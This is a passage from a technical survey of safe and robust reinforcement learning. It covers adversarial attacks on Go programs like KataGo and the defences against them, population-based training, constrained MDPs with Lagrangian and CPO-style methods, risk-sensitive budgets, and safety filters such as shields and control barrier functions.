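| Nine rounds | Attacker restarted from an early version | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Same attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Attacker restarted from the 2023 one | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | 2023 attacker, trained further | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

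The last column gives the attacker's training computation as a percentage of the defender's, including the training of any earlier attacker it started from. For those attacks, the percentage overstates the computation needed by someone who already had the earlier network. The larger-ring attacker needed only 293 additional GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor), or about 0.7% of the computation used to train KataGo. The 467% in the last row is high because the vision transformer was trained for only 563 GPU-days. The extra training to beat it took about 409 GPU-days.

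The defences still made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the attacker that was restarted from an early version could hardly win at 4,096 visits, and more training didn't help. But the defender from the arms race was weaker at ordinary play, losing 66% of its games against the original KataGo when both used 4,096 visits. In the arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

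At 4,096 visits, the new attackers' win rates rose from 47% to 65% to 75% as KataGo's developers added more attack positions to its training. The attackers and their training methods also changed, so the rise doesn't mean the defence was making KataGo weaker. Any one attack was easy to fix. After the developers added positions from the December attacks, the 65% attacker's win rate fell to 3% and the gift attacker's fell from 91% to 0%. Only a new attacker showed that the weakness was still there, which is why defences need to be tested against adaptive attacks.

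### Why rings are so hard to learn

KataGo's creator, David Wu, suspected the convolutional network. Commenting on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 forum post, he suggested that the network counts a group's liberties by passing totals from stone to stone. This shortcut would work in more than 99.9% of positions, but in a ring of stones a total could travel all the way round and be counted again. Wu was over 70% confident that the main cause was this kind of network combined with too few examples.

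The vision transformer was vulnerable too. Even the original attacker, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues therefore concluded that convolution was not the cause and that self-play remained a likely candidate. They did not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

The type of network may still matter. Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), compared a convolutional network with one that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. Both played the original attacker 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The attack succeeded 70% of the time against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. However, they didn't train a new attacker against the mixed network, and Tseng and colleagues' defences had also looked good against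 old attackers. Both networks had learned from a million human games instead of self-play, so self-play can't be the whole explanation for the weakness.

All of these results are consistent with a shortage of training examples. Commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence study, Wu explained that rings rarely come up in self-play and that there are a vast number of kinds, which differ in size, in how many liberties each group has, and in whether the group inside can survive. The network's knowledge of ordinary groups doesn't carry over well enough to rings, and each attacker finds one or two of the many gaps.

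The gift attack also relies on a rare case. The defender gives away two stones, expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating a board position forbids the recapture. The rule almost never changes which move is best, and Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions didn't change when he changed the rule. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so extra search fixes it more easily than it fixes the mistake with rings.

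### Training against a population

If self-play fails because the agent meets only copies of itself, more varied opponents may help. Gleave and colleagues had already retrained their humanoid against a single attacker. The humanoid learned to resist that attacker but lost to a new one, and it got worse against normal opponents.

Czempin and Gleave trained one agent against many opponents, each starting from different random weights. In Laser Tag, a game on a small grid, they trained self-play agents for 25 million steps, and a new attacker needed fewer than 15 million on average to start winning. Training against 80 opponents nearly doubled the number of steps the attacker needed, but took about 80 times as much computation. Attackers that kept training eventually beat the agents trained this way too. In the longest runs, they did better against these agents than against the self-play agents,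 perhaps because training against the self-play agents was less stable.

Their other game, Simple Push, needed far less variety, and two opponents protected the agent as well as sixteen did. Attackers succeeded against an undefended agent only after Czempin and Gleave added a channel through which players could send each other meaningless signals. A perfect player would ignore the signals, but the trained agents had not learned to. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed may depend more on how many broad strategies a game has than on how many positions.

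Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) choose opponents more systematically. The algorithm keeps a pool of policies, computes an equilibrium mixture of them, trains a new policy as a best response to that mixture, and adds it to the pool. With exact best responses, the process would eventually reach an equilibrium of the full game, at least in finite games. With limited computation, the best responses are approximate, and *DiffFP* (2025) points out that the pool then fills with under-trained policies.

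PSRO works well in small games. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026), a new variant was the least exploitable of the methods compared, on games such as Kuhn and Leduc, two tiny versions of poker. PSRO does much worse in the video game Street Fighter. *FightLadder* (2024) found that PSRO and league training, another population method, produced stronger agents than simpler forms of self-play, but that humans and newly trained attackers could exploit all of them. According to the thesis *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a new attacker beat the best PSRO agent in 97% or 88% of matches, depending on the side it played. Most of the agents trained on two-player matches were still harder to exploit than one trained only in single-player mode.

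Measurement errors can also make a population method look better than it is. *UC-PSRO* (2026) at first found that a population method had about a tenfold advantage in exploitability over a standard method in a simulated contest between swarms. But a flaw in the reward had led both methods to avoid the mission and only defend themselves. Once the researchers fixed it, the advantage vanished. Over 20 episodes each, exploitability was $-0.39 \pm 1.08$ for the standard method and $0.24 \pm 0.31$ for the population method. True exploitability can't be negative, so a negative estimate means that the attacker was too weak or the sample too small.

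Another approach adds a penalty to self-play for changing the policy too abruptly, which can prevent it from cycling through the same strategies. Such regularised self-play has been used in Stratego, a board game with a game tree $10^{175}$ times larger than Go's. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested it on a small three-player version of the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Newly trained opponents won about 1 unit per round against an early version of the agent but only about 0.25 against later versions. This is encouraging, but the opponents used one standard learning algorithm, and a stronger attacker might win more.

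### Where matters stand in 2026

In an interview that Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu said that the ring problem was "still unsolved" as a research question. KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because its training includes many more examples added by hand. But the examples can't cover every combination, and KataGo still makes mistakes on some large or unusual rings, whereas humans usually understand the idea after a few examples.

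That summer, KataGo's developers released stronger networks based on transformers. *Transformers are here*, from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that they misread complicated fights less often. The earlier vision transformer shows that such a gain in ordinary strength need not make a network robust against a new attacker.

Faster ways of finding attacks would help defenders, since finding them took the most compute in the nine-round experiment. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for situations where an agent plays badly, without training an attacker. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying PSRO or regularised self-play on Go, or updating the defender while an attacker is still learning to beat it.

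The Go results are strong evidence that high average performance doesn't guarantee robustness, but it is less clear how far they apply to other domains. Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness will probably be harder to achieve in open-ended settings than in Go, which has fixed rules and a clear winner. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and nearly all the programs tested learned in much the same way. The humanoid and Street Fighter results show that the problem isn't confined to Go, but those agents were much weaker relative to humans than the Go programs were.

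The attackers could also practise against a frozen copy of the defender for as long as they liked, which real opponents may not be able to do. Czempin and Gleave suggest that a company could slow this kind of training by limiting how often outsiders can query its system. Such a limit would be less useful against an attack learned elsewhere. The human expert, for example, learned a strategy from one program's defeats and used it to beat other programs without access to their networks.

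## Limiting expected harm with a cost budget

Robust training protects return, but it sets no separate limit on harm. A constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP) adds a cost $c(s,a)$ to the standard model, along with a budget $d$ that the expected total cost may not exceed:

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d$$

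The cost might be 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise, or the energy a robot uses at each step. A task can have several costs, each with its own budget. A policy is feasible if it stays within every budget.

### Budgets and penalties

An engineer could instead keep a single reward and subtract $w$ points for each unit of cost. But Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that $w$ has no straightforward relation to the amount of harm the trained policy does. To choose $w$, the engineer therefore has to train a policy, measure its cost, change $w$ and train again.

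The result can also be very sensitive to the weight. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and gave it a cost for leaving a narrower safe area. With a weight of 1, the robot incurred very high costs, and with a weight of 5 it kept its costs low but never learned to earn any reward.

A budget is often easier to specify because the owner can judge a limit such as one fall in 200 trips. Suppose this is the limit on the building site. The rewards stay the same, including the minus 90 for a fall, but each fall also has a cost of 1. The short route earns 9.0 on average with falls on 1% of trips, and the long route earns 8 with none. If the robot takes the short route with probability $q$, its expected return is $8 + q$ and its expected cost is $0.01q$. The budget of 0.005 allows $q$ to be at most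 0.5, so the best policy chooses either route with equal probability on each trip and earns 8.5 on average.

No fixed penalty reliably produces this policy. If the extra penalty for a fall is below 100 points, the short route is always better, and if it is above 100, the long route is. At exactly 100 the routes are equally good, so the robot has no reason to prefer a coin toss to any other way of choosing. A single constraint is enough to require a randomised policy here, although Kushwaha and colleagues associate such policies with tasks that have several constraints.

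### Putting a price on cost

The standard solution is to charge the agent for cost and adjust the price during training until the agent meets the budget. The price is the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, and the Lagrangian combines it with the return:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

For a fixed policy within budget, the bracket is zero or negative, so $\mathcal{L}$ is smallest at $\lambda = 0$, where it equals the return. If the policy is over budget, raising $\lambda$ lowers $\mathcal{L}$ without limit. Solving $\max_\pi \min_\lambda \mathcal{L}$ is therefore the same as solving the constrained problem.

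The Lagrangian method reverses the order and solves $\min_\lambda \max_\pi \mathcal{L}$, which is called the dual problem. For a fixed $\lambda$, finding the best policy is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r - \lambda c$. That leaves only one number to find for each budget. If $\pi_\lambda$ is the best policy at the current price, the slope of the dual problem in $\lambda$ is $d - J_C(\pi_\lambda)$, so a step downhill is

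$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_\lambda) - d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The price rises when the agent is over budget and falls when it has budget to spare. In practice, training the agent to completion at every price would take too long, so most algorithms update the policy and the multiplier together and change the multiplier more slowly.

For the robot, the highest value of $\mathcal{L}$ is $9 - 0.005\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is below 100, where the short route is better, and $8 + 0.005\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is above 100. This value is lowest at $\lambda = 100$, where it equals 8.5, the same reward the coin-tossing policy earns.

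### When the dual problem gives the right value

The dual value is never below the constrained optimum, because the Lagrangian never penalises a feasible policy. The dual value can exceed the optimum, and the difference is called the duality gap. If the robot could not randomise, the best feasible policy would take the long route and earn 8, but the dual value would still be 8.5, leaving a gap of 0.5.

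Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero whenever rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy keeps every expected cost strictly below its budget (Slater's condition). Because a policy's return is a complicated function of its action probabilities, the proof instead uses how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. Any weighted average of two policies' frequencies is also achieved by some policy, so any weighted average of two achievable combinations of return and cost is achievable too. When a problem is small and its transition probabilities are known, linear programming can find the best frequencies directly.

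The theorem covers all policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. If a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total error of $\epsilon$ in every state, the loss in the dual value is at most

$$(B_0 + \lambda B)\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where $B_0$ and $B$ are the largest possible reward and cost in one step, and $\lambda$ is the multiplier for a slightly tighter budget. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most networks in use don't satisfy the condition, since they output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance. A network that outputs an average steering angle and a spread, for example, can't choose evenly between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right.

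They tested the method on a grid where the shortest way to a goal crossed an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. When they computed the exact best path for each penalty, the gap effectively vanished. When they took only one policy-gradient step per penalty, the gap shrank more slowly, but the agent still learned to use the safe bridge.

The result doesn't extend to robust problems. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with uncertain transition probabilities in which the duality gap is positive, and the gap disappears when the uncertainty is removed. The proof fails at the averaging step, because a policy that matches the average of two others under one transition table may not match it under every table in an uncertainty set.

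### Why the multiplier swings

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from the zero duality gap that a constrained problem is fundamentally no harder than an ordinary one, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the multipliers. But knowing the right multipliers isn't enough to find the right policy. At $\lambda = 100$, every mixture of the two routes has the same Lagrangian value, including always taking the short route, which exceeds the budget.

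Suppose the robot always picks the better route under the current multiplier, $\eta$ is 2,000, and the multiplier starts at 5. Each update on the short route raises the multiplier by 10, so it reaches 105 after ten updates. The robot then switches to the long route, the multiplier drops to 95, and the robot switches back. From then on it alternates between the short route, which has twice the permitted fall rate, and the long route, which gives up half a point of return to be safer than the budget requires. The robot stays close to its budget on average over these updates, even though its policy at any moment is one of these two wrong ones.

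Making the robot change its habits gradually doesn't solve the problem. A little algebra gives

$$\mathcal{L} - 8.5 = (q - 0.5)(1 - 0.01\lambda)$$

The robot controls the first factor and the multiplier controls the second. This is the $xy$ game from adversarial training, so small alternating gradient steps circle the solution without getting closer to it.

Neural networks add further delays and errors. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes how the multiplier lets the agent behave unsafely while it is still small, then grows until the agent is too cautious. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) adds that cost estimates are inaccurate early in training, which can send both the policy and the multiplier in the wrong direction.

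### Damping the swings

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, borrowed a remedy from control engineering. The ordinary multiplier is a running total of past violations, which engineers call integral control. It reacts late because the total has to build up, and it overshoots because the total takes time to come down again. PID control adds a term proportional to the present violation and another for how fast the violation is changing. With $e_t = J_C(\pi_t) - d$, the basic form is

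$$\lambda_t = \max\Big(0,\; K_I \sum_{i \le t} e_i + K_P\, e_t + K_D\,(e_t - e_{t-1})\Big)$$

The proportional term is enough to make the swings in the two-route game die out. Let $x = q - 0.5$, and let $y$ be the second factor computed from the running total alone. With suitable settings, the robot's update becomes $x \leftarrow x + 0.1(y - x)$, the same damped step that leader-follower training produced.

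Stooke and colleagues reported the best results at the time on Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards. They also made tuning independent of the units of cost. (Counting each fall as 10 units of cost instead of 1 would lower the right multiplier from 100 to 10.) But *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and the ordinary multiplier on its own tasks, even after a lot of tuning.

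Belouadah and colleagues add a correction that acts as soon as the agent goes over budget. If $g$ is the excess and $\nabla g$ is the gradient of the cost with respect to the policy's parameters, their algorithm uses an effective multiplier of roughly

$$\lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max(0, g)}{\|\nabla g\|^2}$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Dividing by the squared gradient makes the correction match the distance back to the budget. If the robot always takes the short route, it is over budget by 0.005, and the cost changes by 0.01 per unit of $q$. The distance is therefore 0.5, which is how far $q$ has to fall. Where cost changes more steeply, the same excess calls for a smaller step. The correction is zero within the budget, so it doesn't change which policies solve the original problem.

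Older convergence guarantees avoid the oscillation by averaging. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that these guarantees apply to a mixture of all the policies from training. Using the mixture means storing every policy and drawing one at random, and the one drawn may badly violate the constraint. Engineers therefore usually deploy the final policy, which these guarantees don't cover.

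Recent work tries to prove that the final policy itself converges (last-iterate convergence). Lu and colleagues do this with an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared penalty for violations:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\beta}(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big(\max\big(0,\; \lambda + \beta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)^2 - \lambda^2\Big)$$

For the robot, the squared term breaks the tie at $\lambda = 100$, making the coin toss strictly the best policy. With $\beta = 20{,}000$ and a multiplier that starts at zero, the robot takes the short route on 100% of trips, then 75%, then 62.5%, and each further update halves the gap to 50%.

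In general, reaching an error of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ multiplier updates and $1/\epsilon^6$ policy-gradient evaluations, so under this bound, halving the error takes 64 times as many evaluations. The proof covers small tabular problems and a simple class of parameterised policies. There is no such proof for neural networks, but in tests with them the method performed about as well as established ones.

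### Constrained Policy Optimization

CPO, an algorithm by Achiam and colleagues, calculates the multiplier from scratch at every update instead of keeping a running total that can lag behind. It extends TRPO, which limits how far the policy may change in one step.

The difficulty is predicting the cost of a new policy without running it. CPO uses a surrogate, an estimate based on episodes from the current policy $\pi_k$. The advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much more return an action brings than the policy's average from that state, and $A_C(s,a)$ is the same for cost. The new policy solves

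$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_k,\, a \sim \pi}\left[A(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_k,\, a \sim \pi}\left[A_C(s,a)\right] \le d$$

and the average KL divergence between the new and old policies may not exceed $\delta$. The surrogate accounts for the new policy's actions but assumes that it visits the same states as the old one. The KL limit keeps that assumption roughly true.

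A network with thousands of parameters makes even this problem too hard to solve directly, so CPO simplifies it again. Each update runs as follows:

1. Collect episodes with the current policy. Estimate the gradient of the return $g$, the gradient of the cost $b$, the amount over budget $e$, and a matrix $H$ that measures how quickly KL divergence grows with the size of a step.
2. Find the step $\Delta$ that maximises $g^\top \Delta$ while satisfying $e + b^\top \Delta \le 0$ and $\frac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H \Delta \le \delta$. The cost constraint is now linear, which makes the problem easy to solve.
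3. If no permitted step can meet the budget, take a recovery step instead. This ignores reward and reduces cost as far as the KL limit allows: $\Delta = -\sqrt{2\delta/(b^\top H^{-1} b)}\; H^{-1} b$.
4. Shorten the step until the surrogates, as estimated from the episodes, satisfy the constraints.

With exact gradients and $\delta = 0.01$, a robot that takes the short route on 30% of trips would increase that share to 36%, then 43%, then 50% over three updates. The KL limit would have allowed a slightly larger third update, but the cost constraint caps the share at 50%.

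Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on how far one exact update can exceed the budget:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon_C$ is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. The bound is very loose. With $\delta = 0.01$, a discount factor of 0.99 and $\epsilon_C = 0.1$, it allows the cost to exceed the budget by 140, even though the total discounted cost can't exceed 100 if a step can cost at most 1.

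A stronger version of the theory guarantees that every update stays within budget, but its steps would be too small to be useful. CPO takes larger steps and gives up that guarantee. The practical algorithm also relies on sampled gradients and a linear approximation, so even the looser bound doesn't strictly apply. To leave a margin, Achiam and colleagues usually added to the constrained cost a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon.

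In the original experiments, CPO kept the cost close to its limit on every task. A multiplier method with the same KL-limited policy updates often overshot or undershot the limit. In one case, the cost stayed roughly within budget until the four-legged robot learned to run, then jumped before the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations on the simplest tasks but substantially reduced return. Later results have been less favourable to CPO, partly because of its recovery step.

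### What an average budget permits

A robot that tosses a coin between routes still faces a 1% chance of falling each time it takes the short one. It meets the budget only because it goes that way less often. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) argue in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* that this is a general weakness of constrained MDPs. An optimal policy can be overly cautious most of the time and catastrophic occasionally, as long as the average stays within the budget.

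Averaging over time also hides danger. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, give the example of a self-driving car, which has to keep a safe distance at every moment, not just on average over a journey. Discounting makes this worse. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 500 adds less than 1% as much to the expected cost as one at the start.

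Three imaginary policies show how different episodes can be under the same average. Each has a mean cost of 20, within a budget of 25:

| Cost per episode | Chance of exceeding 25 | Average of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 0% | 20 |
| 200 in one episode out of 10, otherwise 0 | 10% | 200 |
| 500 in one episode out of 25, otherwise 0 | 4% | 200 |

A chance constraint limits the middle column by requiring the total cost to stay at or below a threshold $b$ with probability at least $\eta$, which Gu and colleagues write as $P\left(\sum_t c_t \le b\right) \ge \eta$. With $\eta = 0.95$, this would rule out the second policy but allow the third, because the constraint doesn't depend on how large a violation is. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) accounts for the size of violations by averaging the cost over the worst share of episodes. The last column shows it for the worst tenth,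 and a limit of 25 on it would rule out both the second and third policies.

These limits matter when some episodes can do much more harm than others. They add little when harm either happens once or not at all. If the robot's only cost is 1 for a fall that ends the trip, its average cost equals its chance of falling, so the owner could limit that chance by setting a smaller budget.

### Keeping track of the remaining budget

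An agent that has used most of its budget should take fewer risks than one that has used none. A policy that depends only on the current state can't make this adjustment, because two agents in the same state can have different amounts of budget remaining. State augmentation solves this by adding the remaining budget to what the agent observes.

*Saute RL* does this and penalises the agent for exceeding the budget. On a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal past hazards, its mean cost during training was 0.22, compared with 16.7 for TRPO with a multiplier and 19.9 with no constraint. A method that limited CVaR averaged 1.0. All four methods scored between 2.7 and 3.0 on the task. At least 99% of Saute RL's episodes had no cost, so the rest must have averaged at least 22 each to produce a mean of 0.22.

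Moghimi and Ávila Pires combine state augmentation with a stricter limit. Their method, UCP, uses a multiplier, but it charges the agent only for cost above the budget, so a cheap episode can't make up for an expensive one. During training they also vary the starting budget at random, which lets the owner choose a budget afterwards without retraining. They tested each part separately on a similar driving task with a budget of 25:

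| What the method limits | Remaining budget visible | Starting budget varied | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | No | No | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29% |
| Average cost | Yes | No | 36.8 | 21.1 | 33% |
| Average cost | Yes | Yes | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36% |
| Excess over budget | Yes | No | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% |
| Excess over budget | Yes | Yes | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9% |

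All five meet the average budget, but the first three exceed 25 in about a third of episodes. Showing the agent its remaining budget did not help by itself. Limiting the excess produced the large drop and reduced return by about 2% to 18%, depending on which versions one compares.

Setting a separate budget for each type of harm can also help. On a harder version of the task, UCP earned a reward of 12.5 at a total cost of 17.2 when it added all types of harm together. With separate multipliers for driving through hazards, touching vases and moving vases, it earned 14.2 at a cost of 12.5.

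### Limits at every step

Some limits must hold at every moment. Kushwaha and colleagues give the examples of a drone's altitude range and a motor's maximum torque. Exceeding the torque limit even once can damage a robot arm. A per-step constraint requires $c(s_t,a_t) \le d$ at every step, so staying below $d$ at other steps does not make up for a violation.

Lin and colleagues replace the cost budget with the chance of never leaving a set of safe states. Over a long run of $n$ steps, that chance scales roughly as $e^{\Lambda n}$, where $\Lambda$ is zero for a perfectly safe policy and negative otherwise. One controller keeps $\Lambda$ as close to zero as possible even if a second controller, which does the task, picks the worst action for safety. The task controller then learns to perform well within the limits the first one sets. The convergence proof assumes a finite number of states,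 and the tests used a grid world and a driving task with a fixed layout.

### A budget of zero

Multiplier methods handle a budget of zero badly, though it is the obvious choice when any harm is unacceptable. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, point out that cost can never be below zero, so the multiplier can only go up. If it starts too low, the agent may be unsafe for a long time, and if it gets too high, it can't come back down. The zero-gap theorem of Paternain and colleagues also doesn't apply, because no policy can have an expected cost below a budget of zero.

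CPO nearly always has some cost left to remove, so many of its updates are recovery steps that ignore reward. Wagner and colleagues construct an example that works like a room containing a prize and a hazard. The best policy enters the room and takes the prize without touching the hazard. But while the agent still sometimes touches the hazard, entering more often raises the cost, so CPO never makes entering more likely and ends up with a safe policy that mostly stays outside.

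At each update, their algorithm, SB-TRPO, computes the largest cost reduction possible within the KL limit, requires only a fraction $\beta$ of it, and uses the rest of the step to increase reward. It does this by mixing the best step for reward with the best step for safety. Suppose the reward step would raise cost by 1, the safety step would lower it by 4, and $\beta$ is 0.75. The update then has to lower cost by 3, which takes a mixture of 20% reward step and 80% safety step. With $\beta = 1$, the idealised method is essentially CPO. Wagner and colleagues proved that, for any $\beta$ strictly between 0 and 1, it converges to zero cost and the highest reward possible at that cost, provided that the task has finitely many states and actions, a zero-cost policy exists and every update is exact.

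They compared SB-TRPO with existing methods on simulated tasks, all with a budget of zero. Each cell shows the average return, with every episode that had any violation counted as 0, and then the share of episodes with no violation:

| Method | Car Circle | Point Goal | Car Goal | Hopper Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 / 99% | 1.6 / 68% | 1.4 / 66% | 860 / 100% |
| CPO | 0.96 / 99% | −1.3 / 86% | −0.73 / 82% | 880 / 100% |
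| TRPO with multiplier | 11 / 81% | 0.09 / 79% | 0.23 / 75% | 72 / 60% |
| PPO with multiplier | 7.5 / 86% | 1.3 / 47% | 1.2 / 45% | 510 / 58% |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 0.96 / 91% | −1.8 / 81% | −0.59 / 69% | 860 / 84% |

SB-TRPO offers the best compromise on the first three tasks. CPO is safe more often on the two Goal tasks, but it earns a negative return there. Giving the older methods a budget of 15 instead of zero made them less safe and brought little extra reward on the easier tasks.

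The Point Goal results also show how lenient an average budget can be. SB-TRPO's mean cost there was 18, which would meet the benchmark's usual budget of 25, yet about a third of its episodes had a violation, and those episodes averaged a cost of about 56. None of the methods came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. Wagner and colleagues attribute this partly to noisy gradients and to how rarely the agent encounters a cost, and they recommend adding safeguards during deployment.

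## Blocking unsafe actions before they happen

A safety filter checks each action before the robot carries it out. It passes safe actions unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with either the nearest safe action or an action from a backup policy, such as braking. A cost budget shapes the policy during training but can't block harmful actions that the finished policy chooses.

An action can be unsafe long before it does harm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down well before the edge. A filter therefore needs a controlled-invariant set, a set of safe states in which the agent always has at least one action that is certain to keep it in the set. An action is safe if it keeps the agent in this set. The main difficulty in building a filter is finding such a set.

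### Shields

A shield is a filter computed from a formal rule and a simplified model of the environment. The rule is written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. For example, *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes "at every step, no collision occurs" as $\Box(\neg\text{COLLIDE})$.

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second, and an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres. After opening or closing the valve, the controller has to leave it that way for at least three seconds. The agent learns to save energy, and the shield enforces the rules. The computer builds the shield in three steps:

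1. Combine the rules and the model into a game. On each turn, the environment picks any change in water level that the model allows, and the controller opens or closes the valve. This game has 602 states.
2. Remove every state from which the environment could force a violation.
3. In each remaining state, permit only the actions that lead to another remaining state, whatever the environment does.

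The finished shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres, enough to fill the tank from 94.

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. The second kind also works with a policy that has finished training. In one test, an agent learned to drive a simulated car around a block. Without a shield, it was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded agent never crashed and learned faster. Computing the shield took two seconds, because its model recorded little more than which sides of the car were close to a wall.

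### Control barrier functions

Shields need a finite model, but a robot's position and speed vary continuously. A control barrier function $h(s)$ measures how far a state is from danger. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on the boundary and negative outside. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, require every action to satisfy

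$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t)$$

where $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. The agent may use up at most a fraction $\eta$ of its remaining margin in one step.

Suppose $h$ is a robot's distance from a wall, currently 5 metres, and $\eta$ is 0.2. After its next move, the robot must be at least $0.8 \times 5 = 4$ metres away. If the policy asks for a 3-metre move towards the wall, the filter cuts it to 1 metre. From 4 metres away, the robot can move at most 0.8 metres closer, and from 3.2 metres, at most 0.64. After $n$ moves it is still at least $5 \times 0.8^n$ metres away, so it never reaches the wall.

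In general, the filter looks for the permitted action closest to the proposed one:

$$a_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_a \|a - a_{\text{proposed}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(f(s,a)) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s)$$

Here the model $f$ predicts the next state. If $h(f(s,a))$ is linear in the action, a computer is fast enough to solve this problem at every step.

A small $\eta$ makes the robot approach the wall slowly. To get within half a metre of it, the robot needs 11 moves with $\eta = 0.2$ and 45 with $\eta = 0.05$. Without a filter, two 3-metre moves would be enough. With $\eta = 1$, the robot can drive right up to the wall, and with $\eta = 0$ it can't move any closer.

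### Reachability, backup policies and Lyapunov functions

Distance works as a barrier function here only because the robot stops at the end of each move. A robot travelling at 3 metres per second that can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 2.25 metres to stop, so it can no longer avoid a collision if the wall is 2 metres ahead.

Reachability analysis finds such states. Let $g(s)$ be the present safety margin, in this case the distance to the wall. Let $V(s)$ be the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it does everything it can to stay safe. When each action has one predictable result $s'$,

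$$V(s) = \min\left\{g(s),\; \max_a V(s')\right\}$$

For the moving robot, $V$ is the distance to the wall minus the braking distance. $V$ is 2.75 when the robot is 5 metres away and −0.25 when it is 2 metres away. The states where $V$ is zero or more form the largest set in which any filter can keep the agent safe.

Computing $V$ exactly is practical only for small systems. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the limit at about six continuous state dimensions. A neural network can approximate $V$ in larger systems, but its errors remove the guarantee.

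At each step, a rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by the backup policy, and it allows the action only if the simulation safely reaches a known safe state, such as a standstill. This avoids computing $V$ for every state. If the backup policy is poor, the filter also rejects actions from which a better policy could have recovered.

Engineers can also use a Lyapunov function, which is zero at a target state, positive elsewhere, and never increases under a given controller. The energy of a pendulum with friction behaves this way. If the function's value starts below some level, it stays below that level, so the system can't leave the region of states where the value is that low. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) explains that engineers mostly use Lyapunov functions to prove stability and barrier functions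 to enforce constraints.

### What a filter does to learning

If the policy proposes a 3-metre move and the filter allows only 1 metre, the robot moves 1 metre. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the critic on the executed action, since otherwise the critic learns values for actions that never happened. Recording the proposed action can also work if the filter is permanent, because the agent can treat the filter as part of its environment. But then nothing trains the agent to stop proposing 3-metre moves, so if an engineer later removes the filter, the robot will hit the wall on its second move.

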